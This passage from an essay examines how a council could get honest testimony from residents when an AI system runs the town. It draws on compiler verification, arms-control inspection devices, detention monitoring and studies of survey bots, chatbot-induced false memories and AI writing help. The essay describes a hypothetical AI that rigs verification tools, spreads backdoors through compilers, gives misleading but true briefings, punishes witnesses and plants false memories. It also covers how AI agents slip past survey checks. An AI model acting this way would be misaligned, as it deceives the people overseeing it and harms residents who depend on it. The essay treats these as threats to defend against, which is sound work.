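Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, gave a formal proof of the method and demonstrated it on four compilers, including a Lisp compiler that someone had deliberately corrupted and GCC, a large compiler used in industry. The work on GCC was difficult, and Wheeler thanks a colleague for helping with many attempts that unexpectedly failed and for helping to find out why. A mismatch can have an innocent cause, such as a timestamp in the file, so a council without such expertise might wrongly conclude that a compiler was corrupted.

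A match shows only that A corresponds to its source code. If an AI system wrote that code and it is too long for anyone to read, the council can confirm the match without understanding what the code does.

The method also depends on T, but Wheeler allows T and the computer it runs on to be very slow, and even malicious, as long as the malice doesn't affect the result of the test. To defeat the test, an attacker has to corrupt T in a way that matches the corruption in A. Wheeler recognises that an attacker could corrupt several compilers, and argues that someone who subverted a few of the most widely used ones could control almost every computer in existence.

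If the managing system writes all the compilers, it can do this easily. T puts A's backdoor into B, B passes it on to C, and C matches A perfectly. The council therefore gets a match whether its tools are all clean or all compromised. Ten more compilers from the same system would add little evidence, as would ten more residents reading from the same script.

The council needs at least one tool that the system didn't influence. Since speed doesn't matter, people could write a small compiler by hand or use an old one. A compiler from before the managing system existed can't contain a backdoor that the system designed, unless the system has tampered with the surviving copy. But it must support the language s is written in and run on a trustworthy computer. The final comparison also needs a trustworthy computer, because a corrupt one could report a false match.

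### Devices for parties who distrust each other

Arms-control inspectors have a similar problem with measuring devices. They want to confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, but the host country can't let them see the warhead's design. Researchers have developed information barriers, devices that measure radiation and display only whether the object passes or fails. The host worries that the device will leak secrets, and the inspectors worry that the host has rigged it. If the host builds the machine and controls the inspection, "you can design a machine that always gives you a green light", the Princeton researcher Alexander Glaser said in Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019). The council is in the inspectors' position, and the managing system is in the host's.

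Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a June 2009 test of a device the two countries designed together. Norway played a nuclear-armed state dismantling a bomb, and Britain played a state without nuclear weapons that sent inspectors to watch. Radioactive cobalt took the place of plutonium. The device showed a green light if it detected the declared material and a red one if it didn't. Its parts were easy to replace, so inspectors could ask the host to swap one and then examine the part removed. They used the device four times during the visit, and it confirmed the material each time. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had gone through the whole process.

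But the inspectors hadn't authenticated the equipment that the host supplied. None of their measures could confirm that the object was the declared weapon in the first place, which Norway and the United Kingdom call the initialization problem. A host could have started with a fake bomb that contained the right material, and the inspectors would have tracked it to the end. Some seals also peeled off the painted walls, and they found vehicles almost impossible to seal.

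The team later tested a version on real plutonium. They wrote its software twice, once for a compiler and once in assembly code, which is closer to the machine's own instructions, to find out whether one would be easier to authenticate. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) still describes the device as a research tool and warns that inspectors who get to know their hosts may mistake trust in them for confidence in the process. Councillors who have worked with a helpful managing system for years could easily make the same mistake and trust it not to alter Ruth's recording, even though they have no way to tell if it did.

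Choosing devices at random can make rigging them riskier. *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, proposes that both parties develop a device together and that the host approve several copies. The inspectors then pick one copy at random to use and take at least one other home to examine. Suppose the managing system supplies ten recorders, and the council randomly picks one to use and another to examine. The system does best by rigging five, which gives it a 28 percent chance that the recorder in use is rigged and the examined one is clean. If the council examines four, the system's best chance of going undetected with a rigged recorder in use drops to 11 percent.

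These figures assume that the examiners can recognise a rigged recorder. Arms inspectors can have their own engineers open a device in their own laboratory with their own tools. If the council's only laboratory runs on the managing system's equipment, the council could examine nine of the ten recorders and still not learn whether any of them had been rigged.

### Three recorders for Ruth

A modern recorder kept offline would be the easiest to use. It records long interviews clearly, and the clerk can make exact copies. But its processor may contain billions of transistors, and no one in town could check what they all do.

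Hardware from before capable AI is easier to trust. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, has 4,237 transistors, and enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit. The inspection program is about 4,000 bytes long and takes two to three minutes to compare an object's radiation with a stored pattern. It clearly distinguished a cobalt source from the same source with a little caesium added, in tests with 150 measurements of each.

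Kütt and Glaser argue that such old hardware has too little processing power to hide much. They also think it implausible that chipmakers of that time planted a still-undiscovered flaw that would defeat an inspection system nobody had yet designed. That reasoning is even more convincing for a survey about Ruth's clinic. But factories still make the 6502, so the council would have to show that its chip was old, or at least that it followed the original design. Kütt and Glaser planned to explore checking the design with X-ray microscopy and suggested that proof of a part's age might also work. Their prototype also contains some new hardware, two circuit cards they designed to connect the radiation detector.

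An old computer would also limit what Ruth could record. The 6502 can address only 65,536 bytes of memory at once. Telephone-quality sound takes about 8,000 bytes a second, so that memory would hold about eight seconds of her voice. The same memory would hold roughly 10,000 words of text, so Ruth could type her answer instead.

A phonograph or a simple tape recorder can capture a resident's voice without a processor or software. The phonograph's needle moves with the sound and cuts a groove, and a mechanic can see every working part. The machine cannot distinguish criticism from praise. The managing system could supply faulty blanks or hide a chip in a newly made case, so the clerk should open the machine and test it by recording her own voice. Such a machine is probably the best choice for interviewing only a few dozen residents, at least while the council can find spare parts.

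The recording still needs protection after the interview. In the 2009 exercise, inspectors fixed a random pattern of glitter to each seal with adhesive. They photographed the pattern and later used their own software to compare the photographs by switching quickly between them. The clerk could seal the cassette's case in the same way, but photograph it on film and compare the prints by eye.

### Fingerprints and false originals

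Digital records can be checked more exactly with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, which is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a record. Changing even one letter of the record produces a different fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another record with the same fingerprint. If the clerk copies the fingerprint of Ruth's answer onto paper and reads it out at a public meeting, anyone can recalculate it from the digital record years later and compare the two.

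Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020), in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, designed such a check for warhead inspections. They put the secret radiation pattern on a punched card with room for 512 bits and published the card's fingerprint, which is 128 characters long and can be copied by hand. At each inspection the device reads the card and displays its fingerprint, so the inspectors can confirm it is the same card without learning what is on it.

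The card also has 208 bits of padding, which the host can choose arbitrarily. Ruth's answer would need something similar if the council wanted to keep it secret. If she had only four ratings to choose from, the managing system could calculate the fingerprint of each and see which matched hers. Storing a long random number with her answer would prevent this, as long as the system didn't have the number.

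For 1,000 interviews, the clerk would have to copy 128,000 characters. She could instead list all the fingerprints, calculate one fingerprint for the whole list and copy only that. The council could then detect a change to any interview, though it would need to keep the list to find out which one had changed. It would also need a trustworthy computer for the calculation, since a corrupt one could display the expected answer. And it would need spare copies of the interviews, because a fingerprint can't be used to restore the original.

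A fingerprint also can't show that the record was accurate to begin with. If the recorder drops "I've stopped asking" before anyone calculates the fingerprint, the shortened answer will pass every later check. Glaser and colleagues face the same problem with a false pattern on the card. They would first test the card on a trusted warhead, which the inspectors might choose directly from a missile. For an interview, the trusted reference is Ruth. She can listen to the whole recording, or read her typed answer on paper, and sign the sheet showing the fingerprint only if nothing is missing.

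Timing also matters for older archives. If the council fingerprints its existing recordings before the managing system has access to them, the system can't rewrite them later without leaving a trace. If the council waits until afterwards, the fingerprints will show only what the files contained on the day of fingerprinting, and some people who could have said whether a recording was genuine may have died.

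## Face-to-face interviews

A seal or a fingerprint can protect a recording once it exists, but can't show that a person was speaking. A clerk who sits across the kitchen table from Ruth can see that a person is speaking. If the two have met before, or a neighbour introduces them, the clerk also knows that the person is Ruth. The council can't be sure of either when an answer arrives over the town's network, and researchers disagree about how many of today's online survey answers come from people.

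### Who answers an online survey

Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, describes an AI program he built that completes online surveys on its own. For each survey, the program receives a made-up identity, with an age, income, education and home state drawn to match census figures. It records its answers so that later ones are consistent with them. It waits about as long as a person with that education would need to read the question, then types one key at a time, making and correcting typos.

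Researchers try to catch careless people and simple programs with attention checks, such as a question that includes an instruction to choose a particular answer. Westwood ran his program through 20 of these checks, 300 times each, and it made 10 mistakes in the 6,000 trials. When instructed to type 17 if it was human and the first five digits of pi if it was a language model, it typed 17 every time. It also declined nearly all the tasks that are easy for an AI but hard for most people, such as quoting the US Constitution exactly.

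A single added instruction to favour a political party skewed the program's answers about candidates and the president. The program still reported the party affiliation of its made-up identity, so it would have looked like an ordinary respondent. Westwood then examined seven national polls, averaging about 1,600 respondents each, from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Between 10 and 52 fake respondents would have changed which candidate was ahead.

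These numbers are small because the race was close. A lead of 3 points among 1,600 people is 48 people, so 49 fake answers for the other candidate would reverse it. A larger shift takes far more. To raise the favourable share in a survey of 1,000 residents from 60 to 70 percent, the managing system would have to add about 333 fake favourable answers. Westwood also says that fake respondents would have to get into the sample, and that polls which draw addresses or phone numbers at random are probably immune. Ruth's council wouldn't have that protection if it drew addresses from the system's own register.

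In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that it is much easier for an AI to complete a survey than to stay on a survey panel. The better panel companies follow each account over time, check its device and compare its behaviour across surveys. They say Westwood didn't show that an AI could pass as a member under those conditions, and that he withheld the code others would need to test his claims. The journal that published his paper rejected the reply. One of the reply's authors works for Prolific, which recruits people for online studies, and another used to advise it.

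Both of those authors also worked on a field study, *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* (Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues, 2026). The researchers recruited 5,200 respondents through ten platforms and tested whether a program was completing the survey. They detected programs in 11 to 16 percent of cases on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small paid tasks, and in 1 percent or less on every other platform. Most of the detected programs looked more like old-fashioned scripts than language models, and poor answers from real people did several times more damage to the data.

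Prolific paid for the study and built the detector, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. In a trial, the detector caught all 125 surveys that AI programs had completed and flagged none of the 124 that people had. Westwood, who had declined to collaborate on the study, replied that outsiders can't verify its claims because Prolific hasn't let them use the detector. The trial also used four commercial products and one program of Prolific's own, so it may not show how well the detector would catch a program that someone else built to evade it.

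A second field study, by Chen, Urminsky and colleagues (2026), had very different results. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that between 6 and 41 percent of participants on seven platforms failed tests for AI, compared with 2.4 percent of people tested in person. Some of the gap between the studies may come from people who took the survey themselves but let a chatbot write their answers, since they could also fail a test for AI. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, looked for such people in the summer of 2025, mainly by recording when participants copied the questions and pasted in outside text. They found no programs working alone, but they suspected 8 percent of participants on Prolific and 83.7 percent on MTurk of using a chatbot, in groups of about 50 each, though they couldn't confirm who had.

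My best reading of these results is that fakes are rare on good platforms and common on at least one, but that is little comfort to Ruth's council. A managing system that aims to produce good news would have more reason to build a convincing fake than a fraudster who earns only a small fee for each survey. It would also run the account histories and device checks that Rothschild and colleagues rely on.

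Faking survey responses is getting cheaper. Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, tested nine AI agents 40 times each on a survey that they had also given to 3,242 people. Three of the agents ran on a single powerful computer and cost nothing per survey except electricity. Every agent failed at least one check, but no check caught them all. An instruction hidden in the page caught the free agents every time but never caught the fully commercial ones. Software that logged pasting caught two commercial agents and none of the free ones. The agents' free-text answers gave them away most clearly, although nobody had trained them to write more like the people in the survey. Older attention checks are hardly an obstacle any more. In *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control in Online Surveys* (Panda, Chona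 and colleagues, 2026), three small, freely available models passed them every time.

*Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (Wang, Mamaev and Leckie, 2026) describes a method that looks for patterns across everything a respondent writes. AI programs tend to give answers of similar length and to fill in optional questions that people skip. Given one person and one program imitating a person, the method ranks the program as more suspicious about 75 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the best earlier detectors and 50 percent for random guessing. When set to wrongly flag 5 percent of people, it catches 27.7 percent of programs. In a survey answered by 900 residents and 100 programs, the council would throw out the responses of about 45 residents and 28 programs.

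The clerk in the kitchen needs none of these tests, but she can't see whether Ruth worked out her answer with a chatbot the night before. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* distinguishes surveys that an AI completes from surveys in which a person consults one, and argues that consulting an AI can change which answers people think of as well as how they phrase them. A witness can bring that kind of influence to an interview, just as she can bring false memories and borrowed wording.

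### What the clerk still depends on

If the managing system chose Ruth's address and the others on the clerk's list, it controls whose answers she hears, even when those answers are genuine and given in person. The clerk may also need the system's help to understand them. One of Ruth's neighbours, Amina, speaks little of the town's language, so the clerk would probably use a translation app. If the app turns "I've given up asking" into "I don't need to ask", neither woman will notice, because neither speaks both languages. A bilingual resident could interpret instead, though Amina may not want someone from her own street to hear about her health.

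Devices in the room may also pick up the conversation. The clerk can leave her phone at the town hall, but she can hardly ask Ruth to unplug her medical alarm. They can talk in the park, where they may be out of range of microphones. Even then, the doorbell camera across the street can record that the clerk stayed fifty minutes with Ruth and ten with everyone else, which suggests who had something to say. She could stay equally long at every home, though some visits would then last longer than necessary.

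A face-to-face interview doesn't help if Ruth is afraid of the AI system that delivers her medicine. The clerk can promise not to repeat her name, but Ruth still has to guess whether the system will find out and what it will do if it does.

### A briefing with nothing false in it

Even if the clerk can choose her witnesses freely and has an interpreter and a quiet bench, she still has to decide what to ask. She is new to the job, so she asks for background, and the AI system that runs the infrastructure sends her a file, a map and a list of questions.

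According to the file, the clinic saw 90 percent of patients within two weeks last quarter. This is correct, since residents made 700 requests and the clinic met 630 of them in time. But another 300 residents needed a doctor and, like Ruth, had stopped asking. Of the 1,000 people who needed a doctor, the clinic saw only 63 percent within two weeks. The file doesn't include this figure because the system counts only requests.

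The map is accurate too. It shades every street by the number of complaints in the past year. The river district is almost white because its residents complained often two years ago and gave up when nothing changed. The clerk has four days for her interviews and sensibly spends three and a half of them in the darker streets.

The clerk does reach Ruth, with a list of twenty reasonable questions. The one about health is "How satisfied were you with your last visit to the clinic?" Ruth remembers that the doctor was kind and says "very". The next question is about parks. After forty-five minutes the clerk asks whether there is anything else. Ruth wants her lunch, so she says no.

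Nobody has told the clerk anything false, and every answer she brings back is genuine. She would have found the problem only by asking about appointments that Ruth never requested, and nothing in her briefing gave her a reason to ask. An honest system could easily produce this briefing, since it can only summarise what it has recorded, but a deceiving system could produce the same one on purpose, so the council can't tell from the documents which kind it has.

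The clerk shouldn't refuse all briefings, because without them she wouldn't know that the clinic changed its booking rules in March, and she might not think to ask about the new rules when Ruth mentioned them in passing. It would be better to start each interview with an open question, such as what happened the last time Ruth needed help, before turning to the list. The clerk can also ask every resident what she should ask the next one, so that the residents gradually write their own list. Whenever the file contains a percentage, she should find out who is missing from the total.

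The council can also test the briefing by sending out two clerks, one with the system's file and one with only a list of streets, to interview similar groups of residents. If 11 of the second clerk's 40 residents mention giving up on the clinic and none of the first clerk's do, the briefing is the most likely explanation. The test is cheap, but it only reveals topics that the second clerk's residents think of by themselves. If the briefing leaves out something that residents don't know about, both clerks will miss it.

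### How monitors interview people in detention

Monitors of prisons and camps have long interviewed people in places run by the authority they are examining. The best known is the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation founded in 1863. *Protection of detainees* (Aeschlimann, 2005) describes the ICRC's methods and was written by the head of the division responsible for them. In 2004, the ICRC's visits covered more than 571,000 detainees in over 80 countries. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT), a Council of Europe body, does similar work under a treaty that adopted the ICRC's conditions for visits. Its experts can visit any place of detention in a member country at any time, according to the Association for the Prevention of Torture, which published a handbook on the committee.

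The ICRC won't begin visits until the authority accepts certain terms. Its delegates must be able to reach every detainee covered by the agreement and every room that detainees use, including the punishment cells. They want to see the conditions for themselves and to make sure nobody is hiding a prisoner during the visit. The clerk in Ruth's town would need the same freedom to knock at flats that the register lists as vacant and to sit in the clinic's waiting room.

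The authority must also provide a list of detainees or let the ICRC compile one. A list from the authority may be incomplete, but it still commits the authority to accounting for the people named. If a man is on the list in March and gone in June, the delegates can ask where he is. For the same purpose, Ruth's council could keep a paper list of everyone it has interviewed.

ICRC delegates choose whom to interview and where. They might pick a cell, the library or the exercise yard, whichever seems most private, and within reason they set no time limit. If they can't speak a detainee's language, they bring an ICRC interpreter. They ask another detainee to interpret only if that is impossible. The ICRC doesn't leave these choices to the detaining authority because it has the most to gain from steering them.

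No one else may listen, including guards and other detainees. The 1929 Geneva Convention on prisoners of war required private interviews only as a general rule. In June 1944, an ICRC representative visited Theresienstadt, a camp that the Nazis had made into a showpiece to disguise their crimes against the Jews. SS officers escorted him constantly and didn't let him speak to Jewish internees alone. He left without understanding what the camp was or what would happen to the people in it. The 1949 Geneva Conventions set out a visiting procedure that allows no exceptions, and Aeschlimann attributes the strictness particularly to the Theresienstadt visit.

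Finally, the ICRC insists on repeat visits. Aeschlimann writes that a single visit has few lasting benefits. More importantly for testimony, delegates need to see certain detainees again to find out whether anyone has punished them for talking. They also ask each detainee's permission before passing on anything he has told them. The clerk would have to think harder than they do about what this permission covers. If Ruth agrees to let the council quote her anonymously, and she is the only resident who waited exactly nine weeks, the system can identify her from its booking log. Writing "more than two months" would be safer, but it is weaker evidence.

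### Where the monitors' method fails

Such interviews require permission. Treaties give the ICRC a right to visit prisoners of war, but in civil wars and unrest it has to negotiate, and governments don't always honour the right even where it exists. The ICRC said in a statement that it had been unable to see detainees in Israeli facilities since October 2023. If the managing system controls the council's budget or the doors of its buildings, it too could end the interviews. The council would notice that, but partial access might mislead it, because the interviews would go ahead and look complete.

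After the attacks of September 2001, for example, ICRC officials knew that the United States had arrested certain people but never found them in the American prisons they visited, despite repeated requests to see everyone, as Swissinfo's *ICRC visits new Guantanamo detainees* reported. In a later report on fourteen detainees whom the CIA had held, the ICRC objected that the detainees had been denied access to any independent third party. Interviews in the ordinary prisons, however private and honest, couldn't have replaced interviews with the missing people. The ICRC knew they were missing only because it had information about the arrests that didn't come from the prisons' own lists. Ruth's council also needs a source of outside knowledge, even if it is only a postwoman who remembers who used to live where.

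Monitors can detect reprisals but often can't prevent them. According to Agence Europe's *retaliation against torture witnesses worrying*, the CPT found that officials had apparently intimidated or punished several people it had interviewed, or had got others to do so. Some were put in solitary confinement for invented disciplinary reasons. Others lost support for early release or were assaulted. The cases came from ten countries, including Spain and Greece, that had all agreed to let the committee in.

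A managing system could punish Ruth by delivering her medicine a day late, twice, and blaming the weather. The clerk can go back after a month to ask about deliveries and compare the residents she interviewed with neighbours she didn't. If 10 of 40 interviewed residents had late deliveries and only 4 of 40 others did, the difference would be suspicious but could still be chance. She would need a larger group or several months of records to be confident, and Ruth would be without her medicine in the meantime. A better protection is to interview so many people on each street that the system can't tell who complained.

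Privacy doesn't prevent rehearsed answers either. Even if the SS had left the visitor alone with an internee at Theresienstadt, the internee would still have had to think about what would happen after the visitor left. ICRC delegates therefore treat each account as one person's view and compare it with other sources and with what they see on their tour. The clerk can do the same. If five neighbours in a row tell her that the clinic is excellent, she can walk over and count the people waiting, bearing in mind that the five may share a source.

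Unannounced visits also help. The CPT can make them, and the ICRC sometimes negotiates for permission to do the same. If the managing system can read in the clerk's diary that she plans to visit Ruth's street, it only has to make deliveries there on time for a week. She should therefore choose the street on the morning of the visit, preferably by lot. If she might come on any day, the system has to deliver on time all year, and good reports would then be true.

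Ruth's council can't keep all its findings confidential, as the monitors usually do. The ICRC normally takes its findings to the authority in confidence because it aims to persuade that authority to treat people better. It goes public only if it has established serious and repeated violations, its private efforts have failed and publicity would help the detainees. The CPT also sends the state a confidential report, according to the Council of Europe's *Privacy notice* on its visits. Ruth's council wants to know whether to go on trusting the managing system, and so will residents. It therefore has to publish at least the totals, which gives the system a stronger motive to influence the results than a jailer has to influence a confidential report.

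The monitors also go home after their visits, and an ICRC delegate doesn't depend on the prison governor for her salary, food or children's school. But the clerk lives in the town and depends on the managing system for much the same things as Ruth does. An interviewer from elsewhere would have less to fear, provided a different system, or none, runs the place she comes from.

### People who have left

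The council could also interview former residents, who no longer need the system's deliveries. Historians and social scientists have often had to study closed societies this way. In 1950 and 1951, Harvard University researchers interviewed hundreds of refugees from the Soviet Union, mostly in West Germany, because they could not interview people freely inside the country. The US Air Force paid for the work, known as the Harvard Project on the Soviet Social System.

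Many refugees who hated the secret police and collective farms of the state they had escaped also thought that its free schooling and medical care were worth keeping. They had good reason to condemn everything about that state, and the sponsor presumably wanted to hear them do so, which makes their mixed verdicts more believable than uniform hostility would have been.

Selection bias is harder to deal with. Many of the refugees had left the Soviet Union as wartime prisoners or forced labourers rather than by fleeing, but none had gone back. The bias could be severe in Ruth's town. If 6,000 of 10,000 residents are content, and 1 percent of them and 5 percent of the others leave in a year, 60 contented and 200 discontented people will go. Only 23 percent of the people who left will say that life there was good, compared with 60 percent of the town.

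The council could correct for this if it knew how much likelier discontented residents were to leave. In odds, the calculation is

$$\frac{\text{content leavers}}{\text{discontented leavers}} = \frac{6{,}000}{4{,}000} \times \frac{1\%}{5\%} = 0.3$$

so dividing 0.3 by the ratio of the leaving rates gives back the odds in the town. But to learn those rates, the council would have to know how satisfied the people who stayed are, which is what it is trying to find out. The same 23 percent would also fit a miserable town where everybody was equally likely to leave.

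Comparisons among the people who left are less vulnerable to this bias. The Harvard researchers relied more on differences between groups of refugees, such as workers and peasants, than on the overall level of discontent. If former residents of the river district mention the clinic three times as often as people from other districts, general discontent is a poor explanation, unless the clinic is also why they left. It also helps to choose carefully which period the questions cover. A later American survey of Soviet emigrants in the 1980s asked about the last normal period of their lives before they began planning to leave, so that the upheaval of emigration wouldn't affect their answers.

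Former residents are even more useful for finding out what to ask. One woman who moved away last spring can tell the clerk that the river district fell silent because people gave up, and the clerk can then go there and check. She doesn't need to be representative, because nobody is calculating a percentage from her account. Interviewing her also costs the council far less than a survey.

A former resident may not be as free to speak as she looks. If her parents still live in the town, the system delivers their medicine too. Her knowledge of the town also goes out of date. If the system books the trains and approves moves, it has some influence over who gets to leave. These interviews work only while people can move somewhere the system doesn't run. If it, or a copy of it, also manages the next town, a former resident who moves there has the same reasons for caution as Ruth.

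## How AI shapes what witnesses remember and say

The system that manages Ruth's town may have altered her memories before the clerk knocks, and a woman who moves away takes any altered memories with her. The clerk can pick the door by lot, carry only paper and ask open questions, but she can write down only what Ruth is ready to say. The system could have influenced what Ruth is ready to say over years of daily contact.

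Checks on the channel can't reveal this influence, because nobody knows what Ruth would have said without it. Suppose 60 of 100 residents would call life in the town good from their own experience, and the system's news has led another 10 to say the same. A perfect channel then delivers 70 favourable answers, all of them genuine, and every card matches its copy.

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who encounters the AI. The difference between the groups shows how much the AI changed people's answers on average, though not whose answers it changed. Researchers have run such experiments on memory, vocabulary and written opinions.

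### False memories from a chatbot interviewer

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a shop. After the participants played a short computer game, the team split them at random into four groups of 50. One group had no interview. Another filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false. One of these mentioned the place where the robbers got out of their car, although they had come on foot.

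The other two groups got the same questions from what they believed was an AI police chatbot. One version only asked the questions. The other ran on GPT-4 and also commented on the answers, and the team had instructed it to confirm and elaborate on the false details. When one participant doubted that any robber had a tattoo, the chatbot replied that this didn't match the records and that few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported having seen it.

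Everyone then took a memory test, and nearly all took it again a week later. The table gives the share of the five false details that people in each group accepted.

| Group | Straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| No interview | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Chatbot that only asked questions | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that also commented on answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

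In the first test, people who had talked with the commenting chatbot accepted more than three times as many false details as people who had no interview. A week later, they accepted only 1.8 times as many, because the number had almost doubled in the group with no interview and barely changed in the chatbot group. The memory test itself may have caused some of that increase, since it asked everyone whether they had seen a tattoo.

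Chan and colleagues also report that the commenting chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories. Their scoring makes this hard to interpret. They counted any answer above 4 on a seven-point scale as a false memory and took its distance from 4 as the person's confidence, so every false memory should score at least 1. The group without an interview averaged 0.475, which is possible only if they counted people with no false memories as zeros. The chatbot group's average may therefore be higher mostly because more people in it had a false memory.

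The team told the chatbot to mislead people, so the experiment shows what a deceiving interviewer could do, not how often an ordinary chatbot would mislead anyone. No group faced a human interviewer with the same instructions, who might have misled people as much or more. The participants had watched a stranger's robbery on a screen, and some who said yes may have been trusting the police records rather than remembering anything. An honest system could still have a milder effect. Chan and colleagues point out that chatbots tend to agree with their users, so if Ruth misremembers something, a friendly assistant may confirm it.

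The managing system can use this method without being present at Ruth's interview. In March its app asks her, "Was the nurse who rang during your wait helpful?" No nurse rang, but Ruth had many phone calls that winter and says yes. In May the clerk asks her an open question about the clinic, and Ruth mentions the kind nurse. Tom mentions one too, because the app asked him the same question. The clerk would normally take two separate accounts of the same small detail as good evidence.

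Ruth can check the nine weeks against her calendar, but it has no record of phone calls. Writing a few lines in a notebook on the day she gave up on the clinic would have protected more of her account, provided she did so before getting any questions from the app.

### Borrowed words

People can also pick up an AI system's vocabulary without coming to believe anything false. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues looked for signs of this in podcasts in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), and have since extended the study to April 2026. They collected about 1.4 million English-language episodes and analysed the 824,634 that contained real conversation and that their software classified as unscripted. They wanted unscripted speech because speakers have to think of the words themselves, whereas a script can include words pasted from ChatGPT.

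The team had OpenAI's models polish thousands of texts by people and noted which words became more common. "Delve" was near the top. They then estimated how often podcasters would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never existed. To do this, they combined words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, so that the combination's use closely matched that of "delve" before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The use of this combination, called a synthetic control, after the release was their estimate.

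Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than a synthetic control predicted. Its use did not rise in the same way in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of ChatGPT, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13 of them.

Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, studied a much smaller collection of 1,326 science and technology episodes, half from before 2022 and half from after. Words associated with AI became moderately more common overall, while the frequency of their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" rose by 47 percent, almost the same as in the larger study, but this was an increase from roughly 30 uses to 50 in 22 million words and could be chance. "Realm", another word that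 AI models overuse, became less common. Anderson and colleagues do not settle on a cause because many of these words were already spreading before ChatGPT, which may only have sped up the trend.

Yakura and colleagues have stronger evidence on the cause. When they repeated their analysis with false, earlier release dates for ChatGPT, they found no comparable rise in the words it uses unusually often. They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two words for the same thing, such as "mug" or "cup", chosen at random. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, people described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. The effect was about as large as in studies of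 people talking to each other.

The players in that game did not change their opinions about cups. Two people can both call a plan "meticulous" and disagree about whether it is good. Anderson and colleagues worry that people could absorb political and moral beliefs from AI as they absorb words, but neither study measured beliefs, so this is conjecture. If Ruth and Tom both use an unusual phrase from the system's news, the council learns that they got the phrase from a common source, but not that their opinion of the clinic came from there.

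The absence of such phrases doesn't show that testimony is free of AI influence. By 2026, podcasters were using "delve" less than the synthetic control predicted. The decline began around mid-2024, as the word became known as a sign of AI writing and OpenAI's newer models began using it less, but people were still using AI. A council that looked for "delve" in residents' letters would have wrongly concluded that AI no longer influenced them.

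Vocabulary can still change testimony directly. Suppose the managing system calls the first seven weeks after a request "preparation time" and only the last two "waiting". Ruth reads these terms in every message from the clinic and starts to use them the same way. When the clerk asks how long she waited, she says two weeks, though she remembers all nine and isn't lying. The clerk would do better to ask when Ruth first requested a doctor and what had happened since, because the date of her request doesn't depend on what anyone calls the time after it.

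### Help with writing an opinion

Many residents will want an AI system to help them write to the council. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, tested how such help changes the impression readers get. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each responded to three political proposals by rating their agreement from 0 to 100, listing their reasons and writing a paragraph. One of three AI models then wrote its own paragraph from the rating, the reasons or the participant's paragraph, and the participant could edit the result until it expressed their opinion. About 10,000 other people read the paragraphs without knowing who or what had written them.

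The writers edited the AI's paragraph 23 percent of the time, and most of their edits were small. They preferred it to their own paragraph 63 percent of the time, and in about half of those cases they said it expressed their opinion better.

On scales of 0 to 100, the AI paragraphs made the same writers seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic, but 3.7 points less angry. Readers also thought the writers were better educated and better paid. The AI changed readers' impressions most when it had only the numerical rating to work from, but it also changed them when it had the writer's whole paragraph and only had to rewrite it.

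If Ruth wrote an angry, halting letter about the clinic, a council that received the polished version might think a comfortable resident was offering constructive feedback. The council would also find it harder to tell who is certain about what happened to them and who is guessing, because writers whose own paragraphs sounded unsure gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already sounded sure gained less than 3.

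Röttger and colleagues tested whether warnings would change how 669 new writers used AI text. Some had to acknowledge a notice before editing the AI's paragraph and again before choosing between the two versions. One notice said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, which most writers in the main study had said they wouldn't want. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often people edited the AI's paragraph or preferred it. A printed caution on the town's letter-writing app would probably do little.

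Changing the AI worked better, although telling it to preserve the writer's position made no clear difference. When the team had it produce several drafts and used software trained on readers' ratings to pick the most faithful one, the exaggeration of people's positions fell by about 55 percent. Writers then preferred the AI's version 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent. A company that competes for users has little reason to accept that drop, but a council that wants accurate letters does.

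The writers were paid volunteers who wrote about politics using AI models from 2025. Someone with a personal grievance might edit more carefully. The study also measured readers' impressions, so it doesn't show that the writers' opinions changed. This distortion happens between Ruth and her reader, and a more direct channel can remove it. If she writes the letter by hand without help, the council will read her anger as she expressed it.

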